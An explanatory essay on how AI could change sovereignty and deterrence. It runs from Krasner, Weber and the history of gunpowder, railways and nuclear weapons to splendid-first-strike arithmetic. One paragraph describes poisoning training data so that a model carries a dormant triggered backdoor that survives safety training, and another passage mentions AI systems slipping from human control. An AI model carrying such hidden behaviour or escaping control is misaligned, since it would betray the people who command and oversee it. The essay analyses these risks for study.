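# How AI could change state sovereignty and the capacity of political units to defend themselves

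## What sovereignty means and what a political unit needs to defend itself

Sovereignty is final authority over a territory and its population, together with the practical ability to exercise that authority. Usually one government has both, but a government can have the legal right to rule and be unable to make people obey, or it can rule effectively while most other countries refuse to recognize it.

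Artificial intelligence (AI) mainly affects a group's ability to govern and defend itself. Fighting, policing, taxing and spying have always taken large numbers of people, and AI systems can now do part of that work. If they come to do most of it, what a group needs to govern and defend itself will change, and so may which groups can do it. "Political unit" here means states, but also alliances, cities and self-governing communities, since they too run their own affairs and may have to defend themselves.

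### Four meanings of sovereignty

The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four things that people mean by the word.

- Domestic sovereignty is the structure of authority inside a state and the ability of officials to regulate what people there do. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who wrote while religious wars were tearing their own countries apart, cared mostly about this.
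- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, such as goods, capital, people, ideas and diseases. It is purely a matter of control: a smuggler who gets through does not call into question the state's right to stop him.
- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's internal affairs. The name comes from the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which on Krasner's account had almost nothing to do with the idea. He prefers "Vattelian", after Emmerich de Vattel, one of two eighteenth-century jurists who introduced the rule against intervention.
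- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent entity that can sign treaties.

Krasner called sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". Taiwan's elected government runs the island and takes no orders from Beijing, so it has domestic and Westphalian sovereignty, but it has very little international legal sovereignty, which is recognition by other states. Reuters' *Taiwan's 12 remaining diplomatic allies* listed 12 in May 2026, and Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026) gave the same number in October. Somaliland had even less recognition. It broke away from Somalia in 1991 and has since held its own elections, kept its own security forces and issued its own currency, but no member of the United Nations recognised it until Israel did on 26 December 2025, as Valente reported in *Somaliland's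 New Moment*. By contrast, other governments recognised the communist states of eastern Europe during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union had deeply penetrated their institutions.

These cases provide a baseline for judging how AI could change sovereignty. Krasner's history suggests that states' sovereignty was already limited before any new technology came along. He argued that every major peace treaty since 1648 breached the model in some way. In *Sovereignty*, he added that political leaders have usually honoured the rules on recognition but have treated the rule against outside interference as more provisional. A state that relies only on the rule against interference to keep outsiders away is therefore relying on the weaker of the two norms.

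Krasner also distinguished four ways a state can lose autonomy. Its rulers can give some up willingly through a convention, such as a human rights accord, in which they accept outside scrutiny regardless of what anyone else does, or through a contract, in which their concession depends on the other side keeping its part of the bargain. A stronger state can also take autonomy away through coercion, using threats that the weaker state could in principle resist, or through imposition, dictating terms to a state that has no option but to comply. A government that buys AI from a foreign company starts with something like a contract, from which both sides expect to gain. The arrangement can become coercion if the supplier's government threatens to end it.

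Governments already appeal to all four meanings of sovereignty when they talk about AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) matches each meaning with policies. It matches interdependence sovereignty with laws that keep residents' data inside the country, and domestic sovereignty with the claim of Indigenous nations in Canada to own and control their data. Its Westphalian example is a South Korean effort to build language models at home. The effort was set off partly by an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of Dokdo, which is not the South Korean government's position. The paper matches international legal sovereignty with partnerships, such as the one in which Singapore and Rwanda developed a guide to AI for small states. This last match is loose, because no country's recognition depends on whether it joins such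 a partnership.

### Four things that self-defence requires

Krasner classified kinds of sovereignty. The question of what a ruler needs to keep any of them is older, and the usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber. His lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) defined the state as a human community that succeeds in claiming, for its own territory, "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Success is part of the definition because many groups claim such a monopoly but few achieve it. In Weber's account, people other than officials may also use force, but only as far as the state permits.

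Weber argued that to keep their position, rulers must control both the staff who carry out their orders and the material means of administration and war. Staff obey partly because they think the ruler is legitimate. They also obey for pay and social honour, and Weber thought the fear of losing these ultimately bound them to the ruler. He described the rise of the modern state as a long expropriation, in which monarchs took weapons, offices and finances from people who had held them in their own right, until a single head controlled them all.

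That is an account of a ruler's hold on a territory. Add a foreign enemy, and a political unit needs four things.

A political unit needs means of force to defend itself. AI can make some attacks cheaper by guiding drones and finding flaws in an enemy's software. This may help small units, or it may help whoever owns the most machines.

A political unit needs people or machines that obey orders to defend itself. Soldiers and clerks can refuse orders, desert or leak information. AI could let a ruler do without many of them, provided that the machines follow orders.

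To defend itself, a political unit needs supplies that no outsider can withhold. These have long included fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and AI adds chips and software that most governments can get only from companies under another state's jurisdiction.

A political unit also needs to keep secrets from its enemies, such as its plans, its codes and the positions of its forces. AI gives enemies better tools for stealing these secrets, and the AI system itself is a new kind of secret to protect.

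A shortfall in one of these can cancel out the others. Excellent weapons are of little use to an army if its supplier can switch them off or the enemy can read its orders. But hardly any state has ever fully met all four requirements, and the supply requirement in particular can be met to different degrees. Taiwan, for example, governs itself with the help of American military assistance. For a unit in that position, it is useful to know how long it could keep fighting after the supplier stopped, and what the supplier would lose by stopping.

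### What an AI system consists of

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. To train a model, the developer feeds it enormous quantities of text and other data, sets it practice tasks, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its results. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or an action. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Training uses a great deal of compute in one long effort, while inference uses far less each time. But a government using AI in its ministries and armed forces would need inference around the clock, and above all during a war.

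An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Whoever holds a model's weights and has enough chips can run it. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone may download and run these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take the copies back. The makers of the leading models mostly do not publish theirs. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November, and customers cannot download any of them. Customers send their requests to computers that someone else runs, and the seller can decide who gets which version. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards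 on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification and, through a security product, to enterprise customers.

Model weights can also be stolen. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, the international lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki (2026) pointed out that nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control, that a thief can strip out the safeguards, and that the victim's own system keeps working as before. He compared this with the 2015 theft of background-investigation records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, but argued that weights are themselves a capability, whereas those records were information about American capability. His further claim that a state which loses the asset loses the capability seems too strong, because the owner still has a working copy. The owner loses only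 the advantage of being the sole holder, and only if the thief has the compute to run the model.

Kurosaki also describes an attack on obedience, in which an enemy who can tamper with the training data may teach a model hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears. Researchers showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as 60 dollars. Poisoning part of a dataset is far from controlling a particular army's systems, but safety training does not reliably remove triggered behaviour and can even hide it. A commander's machines could pass every test and still fail him when the enemy activated the trigger.

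### What frontier systems could do by late 2026

By late 2026 the best models could finish about a week's worth of skilled human work, at least where the result was easy to check. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, grades tasks by how long they take people. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and similar models could complete tasks that take a person a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgement lagged behind, and when METR had models design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains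 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress had probably also sped up. In a separate study of Anthropic's internal data, METR found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index behind this figure covers easily checked tasks, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks all such charts mislead, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real, messy work.

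Naam's objection has some merit, but it applies more to some of the four requirements than to others. Success at breaking into a computer is easy to check, unlike success at running a ministry or deciding whether to fight. If the pattern holds, AI will change the means of force sooner than it replaces the people who direct them, though with a doubling time of a few months it is hard to be confident about how much sooner.

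### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about whether AI will strengthen the state are often answering different questions. They may be asking which political units will gain or lose power relative to others. They may be asking who will gain power inside a unit: the head of government, the officials, the citizens, or the companies that supply the AI. Or they may be asking whether humans will continue to direct the unit at all.

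Suppose a government replaces most of its soldiers with armed drones that follow orders. This may well strengthen its position against its neighbours. It also gives the head of government more power at home, because drones that follow orders would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers might. Whether people still direct the force depends on how much the drones decide for themselves and whether anyone could stop them in time. Assessing only the state's strength against its neighbours would miss both the shift in power at home and the question of human control.

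*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) describes states using AI for weapons that strike at a larger scale and from further away, and for surveillance that makes a population easier to govern. Srivastava and Bullock also expect computing resources to concentrate in a few large companies, but they do not think these companies will replace states. They foresee states and companies cooperating and competing at once, with governments seeking control over AI while relying on privately owned AI to govern. They allow that autonomous models may come to take part in decisions, including in ways that conflict with their developers' goals. The essay illustrates these possibilities with examples but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

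Older definitions of sovereignty and the state only partly cover the loss of human control to AI. Westphalian sovereignty means excluding outside authorities. A state whose own AI systems had slipped from human control could still have its borders, its seat at the United Nations and its independence from every foreign government, and so would remain fully sovereign in this sense. Weber's definition fits the case better because it defines the state as a human community. Domestic sovereignty falls in between. It requires an authority that can effectively regulate behaviour, but Krasner, writing in 2001, had no reason to specify that the authority be made up of people.

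## How weapons have changed political units, from gunpowder to the nuclear bomb

A political unit keeps its independence only if it can pay for its own defence or find someone else to provide it. New weapons change how much that defence costs. When cannon can knock down a city's walls, the city has to build better ones. If it cannot afford them, it has to merge with its neighbours, accept a protector or risk conquest. Over a century or two, this can change how large political units are and how they govern themselves.

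Large units can usually afford defence more easily. Some defences cost about the same however many people they protect, so a unit with more taxpayers pays less per head. An army's strength may also grow faster than its size. According to *The Concept of "Military Economies of Scale"*, this was not true of ancient and medieval armies, but firearms allowed more than the front ranks to fight. If every soldier can shoot at every enemy soldier, an army's strength grows with the square of its size. If 20,000 men face 10,000, the larger army fires twice as many shots and the smaller one spreads its fire over twice as many men, so the larger army is four times as strong. In real battles, soldiers cannot all shoot at every enemy, but even a weaker version of the effect would have favoured large states.

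### Gunpowder and the cost of walls

Before cannon, attackers usually failed to take a walled city by force. The walls were tall and thin because builders used any extra stone to add height, which kept out soldiers and most of what catapults threw. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) describes how cannon made this design obsolete. The English used small cannon at Crécy in 1346. Charles VII of France used large ones to retake towns from the English in the 1430s and 1440s, and in 1453 an Ottoman army with an enormous cannon breached the walls of Constantinople. Around 1525 Italian engineers settled on a defense against cannon, the *trace italienne*, with low, thick walls angled to give defenders a clear line of fire.

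The new walls worked, but they were very expensive. Siena built them in 1553 against a threat from Florence, then had too little money left to pay enough mercenaries to defend them, and surrendered. Antwerp began building its own in 1542, and the cost strained its finances so badly that it was less able to defend itself in the religious conflicts of the 1560s.

The economist Richard Bean argued in 1973 that siege artillery had raised the fixed cost of defence so far that local rulers could not survive on their own, which favoured large states. The sociologist Charles Tilly described a longer process in which, in his best-known phrase, "war made the state and the state made war". A ruler who wanted to fight needed money and men. To get them he had to subdue local rivals and set up offices to tax his subjects, and those offices then let him fight larger wars. Tilly's *War Making and State Making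 as Organized Crime* defines the state much as Weber did, but without requiring its force to be legitimate, and compares rulers to racketeers who sell protection.

Many cities tried to stay independent by pooling their money. Mangini and Petroff argue that leagues of cities failed because each member had reasons to contribute little to the common defence. A city in the interior could shelter behind the fortresses on the border without paying for them, and a rich city could spend its money on its own walls, which did little to protect the others. The Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading towns, took territory from Denmark in the late 1300s and then gave it up because its members could not agree on who should pay to hold it. Joint armies were also hard to command. The Swabian League outnumbered its opponents at Döffingen in 1388, but it needed the consent of some forty commissioners to carry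 out a manoeuvre, and it lost.

A king could order everyone to pay and put the walls where they were most useful. Mangini and Petroff looked for signs of this in data on more than 6,000 European towns. Before gunpowder, towns near limestone, which builders used for walls, were more likely to be walled. After gunpowder, distance from limestone stopped mattering, and walls that could withstand cannon tended to stand near state borders. We would expect this pattern if states rather than towns chose the sites and paid for the work.

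The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt objected that war is only part of the explanation. The leagues could raise large armies and did well against kings for a long time. Spruyt argued that territorial states won partly because they had better institutions. A king could standardise coins and measures across many towns, and other rulers knew who would answer for a treaty he signed, whereas a league could not bind its own members. On this view, gunpowder put all European units under pressure, but how well each coped depended on how it made and enforced decisions.

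Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, doubted that large states had prevailed over small ones before the French Revolution. He counted a European political unit as a state if it could levy taxes, was free of foreign occupation and had its own executive. The mean area of these states rose from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for the rise. The median area fell from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790. Small states were also less likely to disappear than large ones, and this remained true as guns and fortresses improved.

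Abramson thinks trade explains Europe's political map better than war does. Towns grew rich in a belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and rich towns could hire soldiers. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France. Large states formed mostly where there were few towns. To check that towns caused the political fragmentation, rather than the reverse, he used changes in temperature that affected how much grain a region could grow, and therefore how many townspeople it could feed.

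His count gives the county of Nassau the same weight as France, though, and is weak evidence of who could defeat whom. Many of his small states also belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, which gave them some protection. The data stop in 1790, just before the wars that ended most of them. By 1815 several hundred German territories had become about forty. Mangini and Petroff suggest a compromise: cities that could afford modern walls kept their independence for longer, and the others had to join a state. That fits Venice and Siena, and it means wealth could make up for small size, at least for a few centuries.

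### Railways and the mass army

Until the nineteenth century a ruler could win wars with hired soldiers and the poor, but the armies of the world wars needed almost everyone. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) attributes most of this change to the railway, though people often credit the French Revolution, which in 1793 declared that any Frenchman could be called on to defend the nation. A large army on foot had to live off the land it crossed, and Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would otherwise have starved. Trains could bring enough food for millions of men in one place.

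To test this, Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analysed 443 observations, each of one country in one year of war. They compared each country with itself over time and looked for jumps at three dates: 1789, the year of the French Revolution; 1859, when France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war; and 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming practical. They found no jump at 1789. After 1859, armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population under arms, which had averaged 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century, rose by about two percentage points. Both army size and the share under arms fell after 1970.

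The team then added each country's railway length to the calculation. A thousand extra kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and most of the jump at 1859 disappeared, which suggests that railways caused it. Governments might instead have built railways because they wanted large armies, but Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments expecting war tended to take over existing railways and, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track. They also point to Britain, where the army was about thirteen times as large in 1917 as in 1813, but the navy only about two and a half times as large. Railways would help an army more than a navy, although trench warfare would also have produced some of this difference.

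Even in France, the Revolution made less difference than is often thought. The army of 1794 had about 732,000 men, twice the peak of the 1740s, but the army of 1918 was more than six times as large as Napoleon's in 1812. Napoleon also let rich men pay substitutes to serve in their place. The finding about the decline after 1970 is weaker than the rest, because great powers have fought few wars since then and the link with cruise missiles disappears when the two world wars are excluded.

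The mass army may also have changed who held power inside the state. Governments conscripted millions of soldiers because paying them a market wage would have required ruinous taxes. By the early twentieth century, most great powers had largely ended the exemptions that had let the middle classes avoid service. A ruler who depends on such an army has reason to keep it content. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the historian Harold James argued that both world wars widened the right to vote because governments had to reward soldiers and their families. He also argued that machines that replace soldiers in combat may now move power away from the people again.

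The evidence for this bargain is weaker than the evidence about railways. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies put a larger share of their people under arms, by a little over one percentage point, but this might be because democracy makes people more willing to serve, not because they received it in return for serving. A government can also reward soldiers with something other than the vote. In the 1940s the Chinese communists recruited peasants to whom they had given land, and the Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without free elections. But the ruler of a mass army cannot ignore the people in it altogether. Nicholas II lost his throne in 1917 after the soldiers in his capital refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them.

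### Herz and the hard shell

The weapons described so far were expensive, but a large enough state could still protect its people from them. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*, the political scientist John Herz (1957) argued that aircraft and nuclear weapons meant even a large state could no longer do so.

Herz argued that people obey whoever can protect them, so the basic political unit is the smallest one that can keep enemies out. In the Middle Ages this could be a castle or a walled town. When gunpowder made castles useless, the basic unit became a territory large enough to have defensible frontiers, with fortresses along the edge and the ruler's own garrisons inside. Herz called the fortified frontier a "hard shell".

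Herz argued that legal sovereignty rested on a state's defensive shell. He took the idea from the philosopher Leibniz, who defined sovereignty as the lawful power to make subjects obey, held by a ruler whom no one could coerce except by war. Leibniz tested this by asking whether a superior could station a garrison in the ruler's territory. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs became established in the same period. Hugo Grotius still thought a ruler could intervene to defend another's oppressed subjects, but barely fifty years later Samuel Pufendorf thought he could not. As late as the 1920s, the League of Nations rejected Liechtenstein because it could not defend itself. The United Nations hardly considers this ability when it admits members, which Herz took as a sign that the old test no longer meant much.

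Herz thought the state's defensive shell had begun to crack well before 1945 (Stirk 2005, *John H. Herz*). A blockade could starve a country without an invasion, a foreign ideology could win over people inside it, and bombers could fly over its frontier. People had worried about attack from the air since 1783, when Benjamin Franklin watched a balloon rise over Paris and asked what prince could afford enough troops to guard against ten thousand men coming down from the clouds. Nuclear weapons made the shell irrelevant, since a few of them could destroy a country whose army was undefeated.

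Nuclear weapons also broke the pattern in which more dangerous weapons led to larger political units. A medieval town could find safety in a kingdom, but by the late 1950s even the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest military powers, could not protect their own cities. Herz (1959) wrote in *International Politics in the Atomic Age*, "Today, with impermeability gone, insecurity is all pervading."

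Herz did not think deterrence solved the problem. Each side may know that nuclear war would be suicidal but be unsure whether the other side knows this too, or whether the other side trusts it to act on that knowledge. Each then has to guess what the other side thinks it believes, and so on indefinitely.

Eleven years later, in *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) admitted that he had been somewhat rash, and wrote of a "new territoriality". One reason was that long-range missiles fired from home had made the superpowers' bases on allied land less important. In the 1950s each superpower had needed those bases, and they had made its allies' borders rather meaningless. Dozens of colonies had also become states since 1957, and their people did not think the territorial state was finished. Even so, Herz feared it was almost too late for the new territoriality, and thought the alternative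 was chaos rather than world government.

He was right in 1957 that no country could reliably stop a large nuclear attack, and that is still true. But he wrongly assumed that a state which cannot keep weapons out cannot survive. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Stirk quotes, argued in 1978 that nuclear weapons worked much like a strong defence. If each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first, neither gains by attacking, and each can keep its territory even though it cannot block an attack. Unlike the protection a fortress gave, however, this safety depends on the enemy's decisions.

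The political theorist Daniel Deudney accepts Herz's first argument and thinks the retraction went too far. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argued that people need a common government whenever they can easily kill one another and no barrier keeps them apart. This was once true of towns a day's march apart, and nuclear missiles have made it true of whole continents. A world state would be dangerous too, since nobody could resist it if it became tyrannical. Deudney therefore wants restraints above the state that bind every government and give no one a monopoly of force, such as strict mutual controls on nuclear arsenals. His model is the early United States, whose states kept their own militias but gave up the right to make war on one another.

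An obvious objection is that states have survived without doing this. From 1972 Washington and Moscow signed treaties limiting their long-range weapons, a small part of what Deudney has in mind, but each kept command of its own arsenal. He can reply that a few decades without a nuclear war are poor evidence about the next few centuries. That seems fair, though it is a better argument that restraints are needed than that governments will accept them.

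### France, Ukraine and who controls the weapon

If no state can protect its cities, a small state with a few bombs may be better off than it was before. The French air force general Pierre Gallois made this argument around 1960. An attacker, he reasoned, compares what it would gain by conquering a country with what it would lose if the country retaliated. Call the gain V, the damage from retaliation D, and the chance of retaliation p. The attack is not worth making if

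p × D > V.

A defender can deter an attacker without matching its arsenal. If the attacker thinks conquering France is worth losing one of its own large cities, but sees an even chance that the surviving French bombs would destroy five, its expected loss is two and a half cities. That is more than the conquest is worth, so it does not attack. Gallois also concluded that no country should rely on an ally's bombs, because no government would sacrifice its own cities for another country's.

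Much depends on p, and it may be low. The RAND Corporation strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, at about the same time, that owning bombs does not by itself deter anyone. The bombs have to survive a surprise attack, the order to use them has to get through, and they have to get past the enemy's defences. A force that can do all this gives its owner a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation with the forces that survive an enemy's first attack. A small force of bombers on a few known airfields might invite an attack instead of preventing one.

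In 1956 American pressure made Britain and France abandon a military operation at Suez, and many in Paris decided that France could not rely on the United States for its safety. France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and had nuclear bombers on alert by 1964. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command and told allied troops to leave France, though the country stayed in the alliance. Since the early 1970s France has also had missile submarines, which are hard for an enemy to find.

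By most standards this strengthened French sovereignty. France made its own warheads, and only its president could order their use. But France was not fully independent, because its early bombers refuelled from tanker aircraft bought in America. It is also hard to say how much the bombs deterred. A Soviet army would have had to cross West Germany and fight the Americans before reaching France, so France had a good deal of American protection in any case. West Germany, which was in greater danger, had no nuclear weapons of its own and relied on the United States.

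When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, more than Britain, France and China had between them. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but none of them promised to fight for it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine has since defended itself with its own army and with weapons from foreign governments, which decide what to send and have at times restricted how Ukraine may use it.

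People disagree about whether Ukraine gave up the means to deter Russia in the 1994 agreement, as those who regret it often say. Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system, so Ukrainian officers could not have fired the missiles. The missiles were also designed to reach America, which made them poorly suited to targets in neighbouring Russia, and the warheads needed servicing that only Russian plants could provide. But Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons and claimed it could block a launch from its territory. Its factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems, and some experts thought its engineers could have replaced the Russian controls in a year or two.

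Both sides can agree that Ukraine could not have fired the weapons in 1994. In Gallois's terms, the damage they could do (D) was enormous, but the probability of Ukraine using them (p) was close to zero while someone else held the codes. The two sides disagree about what would have happened if Ukraine had tried to gain control of them. Its economy was collapsing, Washington was threatening to isolate it, and Moscow might have attacked before the work was finished. The political scientist John Mearsheimer thought in 1993 that the risk was worth taking, because no promise would hold Russia back. He was right about the promise, but that does not show that Ukraine could have paid for a working arsenal or survived the years it would have taken to build one.

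### Predicting what a new weapon will do

By about 1525, a new kind of city wall could stop an army with cannon. An observer in 1460, a few years after Constantinople fell, could reasonably have predicted that no wall would ever do so again. Herz withdrew his own forecast about the effects of nuclear weapons after only eleven years. Both understood the technology largely correctly but did not foresee how people would respond to it, with new walls in the first case and mutual deterrence in the second.

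A country can also have a new weapon and gain little from it. *Inventing the Railroad and Rifle Revolution* (2007), a study of Germany's rise, argues that states adapted successfully to rifles, railways and telegraphs only when they also changed how they thought and organised. In 1870 France had plenty of railways and a better infantry rifle than Prussia, but Prussia used its railways to mobilise faster and in greater numbers, and won. A forecast based only on who owned the equipment would have left out how well each side used it.

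Another weakness of theories about which political units survive is that people tend to base them on the survivors. Abramson objected that the pattern Bean and Tilly described appears in the few large states historians usually study but not in the full set. The nuclear evidence is thinner still, because it comes from one technology over about eighty years, during which no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Deterrence may have worked, or the world may have been lucky, and we cannot tell which from one run of history. Anyone who expects AI to change the balance of force as nuclear weapons did is therefore reasoning from a single case whose lesson is still disputed.

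## Whether AI would change the balance of force as nuclear weapons did

Nuclear weapons changed the balance of force by letting a state that would lose a war threaten its enemy with more damage than winning would be worth. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have rarely been able to force it to give way on anything it cares about. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave this example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, in which he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed how AI could affect nuclear deterrence.

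Most people who compare AI with nuclear weapons expect AI to help the strong, the opposite of what nuclear weapons did. They usually have in mind systems more advanced than today's. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The dispute is over whether the first state to have such systems could overpower even nuclear-armed rivals.

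### Comparing the two technologies

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large plants can make in quantity | Advanced chips, electricity and skilled researchers |
| Visibility | A test leaves fallout and shakes the ground | Data centres are easy to see, but the abilities of the models inside are not |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Copying the weights costs almost nothing, though each running copy needs chips |
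| Civilian use | Reactors have one, but bombs have almost none | The same model can write accounting software and analyse satellite images for an army |
| Private ownership | Governments own the weapons | Companies own most of the leading models, and some publish the weights |
| Pace of change | The basic designs are decades old | Developers release better models every few months |
| Whether possession by itself deters | Yes, against threats to the state's survival, if enough weapons would survive an attack | Doubtful, because rivals cannot be sure what the owner could do with it |

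A race is much harder to manage when rivals' progress can't be detected. The United States learned of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nothing like those filters is likely to exist for superintelligence, and that even in 1949 some senior officials refused to believe the result until they saw more intelligence. The essay adds that a government with nuclear weapons has to control the people who handle them, but one with superintelligence would also have to control the system itself.

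The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on deterrence. As Gallois argued, a few bombs can deter a state with a much larger arsenal, but a state with the second-best AI has no such protection unless the AI helps it build another weapon that can do as much harm. Even nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, recounts how Ukraine used cheap drones in June 2025 to destroy strategic bombers on Russian airfields, although Moscow's doctrine held that a conventional attack on such forces could bring a nuclear response.

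### The case that a leader in AI could overpower every rival

If only one country had AGI, it could put the equivalent of millions of brilliant scientists and officers to work on weapons and plans. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe such a country designing better missiles, flying millions of combat drones with the skill of an ace pilot and overwhelming its enemies' computer defences. It could expect to win a conventional war against any other country and would have a reason to attack before its rivals caught up.

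A country that leads in AI would need a way to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons before it could dominate them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The leading country would then be the only nuclear power left, and could demand tribute from other countries or annex them. Goldstein and Salib take this argument seriously but are unsure that it is right.

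One objection is that no country is far enough ahead. The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems do AI research without people, a process they call an intelligence recursion. If such systems did ten years of research in one, a six-month lead would be worth five years at the old pace.

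*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a leader in AI might then disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to keep the enemy from launching on warning, find its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos and shoot down whatever was left. Pimpale thinks this is physically possible but has been too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. Radar satellites could then look for the wakes of submarines, underwater drones could follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could catch the surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. He thinks this could cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

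Pimpale's argument depends on how much one side must spend to counter a weapon the other side has bought. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is hopeless. Pimpale imagines AI cutting the interceptor's cost to $100,000, which would be a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

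Even the tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. Research, development and overheads account for about 50 to 70 per cent of spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and factory work. Pimpale thinks this is possible, because a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. But the leader would get the full saving only after AI had changed how its suppliers, and their suppliers, worked.

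### The arithmetic of a first strike

Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's entire nuclear arsenal a splendid first strike. Suppose the rival has n launchers, and the attack destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. (Gallois used p for the chance of retaliation, which is a different thing.) The chance of destroying all of them is pⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is

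1 − pⁿ.

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 40 launchers, independently of the others, the attack destroys 36 on average, but the chance that at least one survives is about 98.5 per cent. If the attacker's chance against each launcher is 99 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is still about one in three. For a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 40, the attacker needs a chance of about 99.975 per cent against each, or one miss in 4,000. The defender can also improve its odds by buying more launchers. When the attacker's chance against each is 99 per cent, going from 40 launchers to 80 raises the chance that at least one survives from 33 to 55 per cent.

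All this assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', and a breakthrough in detection could make that assumption false. Suppose a new sensor has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the attacker finds and destroys all 40 launchers if it works and none if it fails. Each launcher still has a 0.9 chance of destruction, and the average number destroyed is still 36. But the chance of destroying all 40 has risen from 1.5 per cent to 90 per cent, and buying another 40 launchers of the same kind would not lower it.

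The sensor need not be perfect for this to matter. Let q be the chance that it works, a the chance of destroying each launcher if it does, and b the chance if it does not. The attacker destroys everything with probability

q × aⁿ + (1 − q) × bⁿ.

With q = 0.9, a = 0.99 and b = 0, this comes to about 60 per cent for 40 launchers.

States can protect themselves against a single breakthrough by keeping several kinds of launcher, since a sensor that finds submarines may not find missiles on trucks. The United States has submarines, bombers and missiles in silos, but Britain relies on submarines alone and normally keeps only one on patrol. In a surprise attack, Britain's n is 1 and its chance of being able to retaliate is 1 − p. Small nuclear powers are therefore more vulnerable to a breakthrough than large ones.

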